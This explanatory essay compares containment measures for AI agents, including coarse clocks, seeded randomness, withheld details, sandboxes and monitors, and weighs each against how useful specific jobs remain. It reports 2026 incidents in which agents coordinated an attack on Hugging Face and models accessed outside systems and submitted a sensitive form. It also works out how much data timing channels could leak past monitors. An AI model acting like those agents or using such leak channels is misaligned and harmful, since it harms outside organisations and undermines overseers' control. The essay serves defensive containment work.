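An agent can sort a spreadsheet without knowing whose it is, but it can't address a letter to someone whose name the overseers have withheld. Coarse clocks and seeded randomness likewise don't affect some jobs but make others impossible. Overseers have to weigh each restriction against the work they want from the system, and against other protections they could build with the same effort.

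### Light, medium and heavy containment

Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by how much they hinder developers. Light containment, which includes firewalls, virtual machines and ordinary software sandboxes, is so convenient that even a team that expects its project to fall well short of human-level AI might adopt it. These measures probably wouldn't hold a superintelligent system, but they could keep a weaker one from escaping before its developers notice that they have made a breakthrough.

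Medium containment adds real costs, but the work still takes less than about ten times as long. Measures at this level include specialised hardware and constant outside supervision, which developers test with drills.

Heavy containment has to meet a much higher standard. Developers need strong theoretical reasons to believe that even a superintelligent system couldn't get around it. They might let the system answer only a few yes-or-no questions and shuffle the answers before anyone reads them. They might also encrypt the whole system in a way that lets a computer run it without decrypting it, or put the data centre somewhere very hard to reach.

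Babcock and colleagues argue that developers racing each other to build human-level AI will not accept burdensome safety measures, because anyone who adopted them would fall behind. They also warn that a researcher may disable an important protection if the container is too awkward to use.

Events in 2026 fit this claim fairly well. In its technical report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI says it had balanced security against usefulness when it designed its test environment, since some tasks needed outside web pages or software packages. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes larger sacrifices. The company paused some tests, stopped its riskier training exercises for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. But it has since resumed most of the tests and training, and neither company describes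 anything close to heavy containment. The claim also depends on competition. If every developer had to make the same sacrifices, none would fall behind by making them, and Anthropic says in the same post that it would welcome a verifiable agreement to pace AI development across the industry.

Babcock and colleagues place withholding information on their scale, but not restricting clocks or random seeds. The drawbacks other researchers have measured suggest where those two restrictions belong.

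| Restriction | Level | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving out names, dates and hardware models | Light | It takes a few settings, and many tasks don't need the details |
| Seeded random numbers for an agent's programs | Light | Programs run at normal speed, though keys that protect other people's data need another source |
| A coarse clock | Medium | Programs slow down by only a few per cent, but some may fail unpredictably |
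| Repeatable output from the model itself | Medium | Reported slowdowns range from under 1% to about two thirds |
| A clock that counts instructions, as in Deterland | Medium or heavy | Programs that mostly compute lose about 30%, but some that use the disk run ten times slower |
| Clock noise with a strict privacy budget over a long run | Heavy | The noise can reach several seconds, which makes the clock useless for timing code |

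Babcock and colleagues class a measure as medium rather than light if it reduces speed only slightly but doesn't work with developers' usual tools, at least until someone fixes the problem. A coarse clock fits this description, so developers would have to test their tools for unpredictable failures before relying on one.

### Checking proofs

These levels describe typical losses, and a particular job can lose much more or much less. A system that writes proofs in a formal language loses almost nothing. Every step must follow from explicit rules, so a fairly small program, the checker, can confirm the whole proof. The result doesn't depend on the time of day, the machine or chance.

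Lean, a widely used proof language, already works largely without a clock. To stop a command that is taking too long, it counts memory allocations instead of seconds, so a proof that stays within the limit on a fast computer should also do so on a slow one. An AI system searching for a proof needs some variety, which seeded random numbers can supply. It needs few environment details beyond the versions of Lean and the theorem library it is using.

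The main loss is access to current mathematics. The system can't look up a theorem proved last week until the overseers add it to the library. It also can't tell how many hours it has spent on an unpromising approach, though counting its own steps is usually a good substitute.

Proving theorems could tolerate something close to heavy containment. If the overseers release only the proof checker's verdict, one bit leaves the container for each theorem. People would know that the theorem was true but not why, which would disappoint mathematicians who wanted the ideas in the proof. If the overseers also release the proof, they lose the one-bit limit, because a long proof can carry a great deal of other information.

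### Making software faster

An agent that speeds up software has to measure how long the software takes to run. Suppose it is working on a function that takes 40 microseconds. A clock that advances in 20-millisecond steps will usually show no time passing during a single call, so the agent has to time many calls together. For one step to be only 1% of the total, the test has to last 2 seconds, or 50,000 calls. Testing a thousand versions of the function this way would take a little over half an hour, which is inconvenient but manageable.

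The agent loses more when call times vary. The first call is often slower than the rest because its data isn't in the cache yet, and one call in a thousand may be slow enough for a user to notice. An average over 50,000 calls hides both problems.

For an agent trying to make code faster, an instruction count is a worse substitute for a precise clock than a coarse clock is. Rearranging a program's data so that more of it fits in the cache can make the program much faster without reducing the number of instructions it runs, so the count would not reflect the improvement. Hiding the processor model also hurts, because cache size and the instructions the chip supports help determine which code is fastest. Seeded randomness helps, though, because it lets the agent test the old and new versions of the code on identical data.

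For this job, overseers would do better to leave the clock accurate and prevent the agent from using it to learn about other programs. They can give the agent a machine that no other program shares, or use an operating system with time protection. The agent could still identify the hardware, but it needs that information anyway.

### Running live services and laboratory equipment

An agent that keeps a website running or operates a laboratory incubator has to act on current information at the right moment, so it needs some source of time. Websites prove their identity with certificates that expire on set dates, and a program with the wrong date may reject valid ones. A laboratory procedure may require 30 minutes of heating.

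A contained system often doesn't need a precise clock. An error of 20 milliseconds is about 0.001% of a 30-minute heating step. The same error would matter for equipment that needs a correction every few milliseconds, and Gray considered fuzzy time unsuitable for controlling equipment in real time.

The bigger difficulty is the data the agent needs for its work. A camera that takes ten one-megapixel greyscale pictures a second produces about 80 million bits per second before compression. If the agent's job is to spot contamination in a dish of cells, the overseers can't blur the pictures much without hiding the contamination. They also can't delay everything the agent learns by 24 hours, as Shovelain and Mckernon suggested for some systems, because a broken website would stay down or the cells would die.

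Replay is also limited in live work, because a recording can't show what the incubator would have done if the agent had chosen another temperature.

They can still withhold customers' names and the details of monitors. But because the agent receives so much real data, restricting what it observes protects much less than restricting what it can do, for example by using an incubator that cannot heat above a fixed temperature.

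### How developers isolate agents in practice

Published descriptions of agent sandboxes in 2026 deal mainly with which tools an agent can use and which machines and networks it can reach. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a free set of tools it uses to test agents. It has helped other testers adopt them, including the independent evaluators Apollo Research and METR.

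The model runs outside the sandbox. When it asks to run code, Inspect, a program also outside the sandbox, sends the command in. Only the programs the model launches run inside, where a coarse clock could restrict them.

The toolkit supports three kinds of sandbox. Docker runs programs in separate containers that share one operating system kernel. Kubernetes manages larger groups of containers, starting or stopping them as demand changes. For high-risk tests, Proxmox provides virtual machines, each with its own operating system.

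UK AISI classifies isolation along three axes: the tools available to the model, the protection of the host machine, and access to networks. None of them covers how precisely a program can measure its surroundings. A program in a Docker container normally reads the host's clock at full resolution.

The two companies at the centre of 2026's incidents have also described their new defences. Anthropic now runs cybersecurity tests by default in hardened sandboxes without internet access, calls for a configuration check before every test, and monitors the model's actions as they happen. OpenAI requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls and is adding more monitors.

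None of these three accounts mentions limiting clock resolution or controlling randomness as a safety measure, though developers may do so without announcing it. Almost all the public evidence on whether such limits work comes from ordinary computer security, and overseers who adopted them for an AI agent would have few published examples to follow.

### Why ordinary isolation comes first

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated, and they could reach one another because they used the same internal service. Greenblatt and two METR investigators found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in around five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents sent about one message or file every six seconds, so a clock that moved only once a second would hardly have slowed them down.

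People had also missed a chance to intervene. In late June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. The staff on call traced it to the cybersecurity tests but advised that the tests could continue.

The October incidents were less serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it should not have, such as submitting a sensitive form. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it cut off internet access for its evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

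Anthropic had already reported more serious incidents, in which its models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the test environments and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic believes none of these incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

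The models were also told in their prompts that they had no internet access, which made matters worse. Anthropic thinks this may have led them to doubt that the systems they reached were real. It now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet", which is still a valid instruction if the network is misconfigured. False details about an environment can therefore make a system more dangerous, even if they don't damage its trust in its developers.

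In both July and October, the agents used ordinary connections that were far faster than any of the timing channels fuzzy time was meant to slow. A common office network carries a billion bits in one second. Trostle's channel, at 50 bits per second, would need about 230 days to carry that many.

An open internet connection also undermines the other restrictions, because an agent can use it to get the current time and unpredictable numbers, and may find details that the overseers withheld. Coarsening the clock before closing that connection would therefore waste much of the effort.

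The incident record is weak evidence that timing leaks are rare, because they often leave no traces for investigators to find, unlike messages and uploaded files. An agent may have learned something by timing its neighbours without this appearing in the 2026 reports. But the case for fixing ordinary isolation first doesn't depend on timing leaks being rare, because an open network is much faster than a timing leak and also defeats the other restrictions.

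### The case for layering both

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic calls secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers, and wants its models to behave well even when other layers fail. These are good reasons to have several layers, but they are not evidence that a coarse clock should be one of them.

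Flaws in sandboxes give a more specific reason to restrict clocks. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues reported that every major sandboxing product they examined had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They recommend overlapping layers, which should be of different kinds because two products of the same kind tend to have similar weaknesses. A coarse clock is a different kind of layer from a firewall, and it stays coarse even if the firewall is misconfigured.

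A second safeguard works as a backup only if it blocks the same route as the first. A coarse clock doesn't help if someone leaves a network connection open. It helps when a system would need to learn a secret by timing, such as a neighbouring program's encryption key, to get through a protected connection. It can also back up hardware defences, which have sometimes left small leaks.

Coarse clocks and monitors reinforce each other more directly, because a coarse clock can reduce the leak rate and a monitor shortens the leak. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 1 bit per second, a 34-hour leak carries about 122,000 bits.

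OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. If they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, it expects them to pause the activity. A channel leaking 1 bit per second could still leak 3,600 bits in that hour, enough for fourteen 256-bit keys, so overseers would also need a much lower leak rate. They would need an even lower rate if the monitor flagged the activity late, which could well happen. Anthropic found that one type of monitor it tested would have missed the most serious of its incidents.

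A coarse clock is worth adding once the network is sealed and the monitors work, if other programs on the machine handle short secrets and the job doesn't need precise timing. A system that writes proofs on a shared server meets these conditions. On a machine that runs nothing else and holds no secrets, a coarse clock would mainly hide details of the hardware, and the overseers would do better to recheck the network settings.
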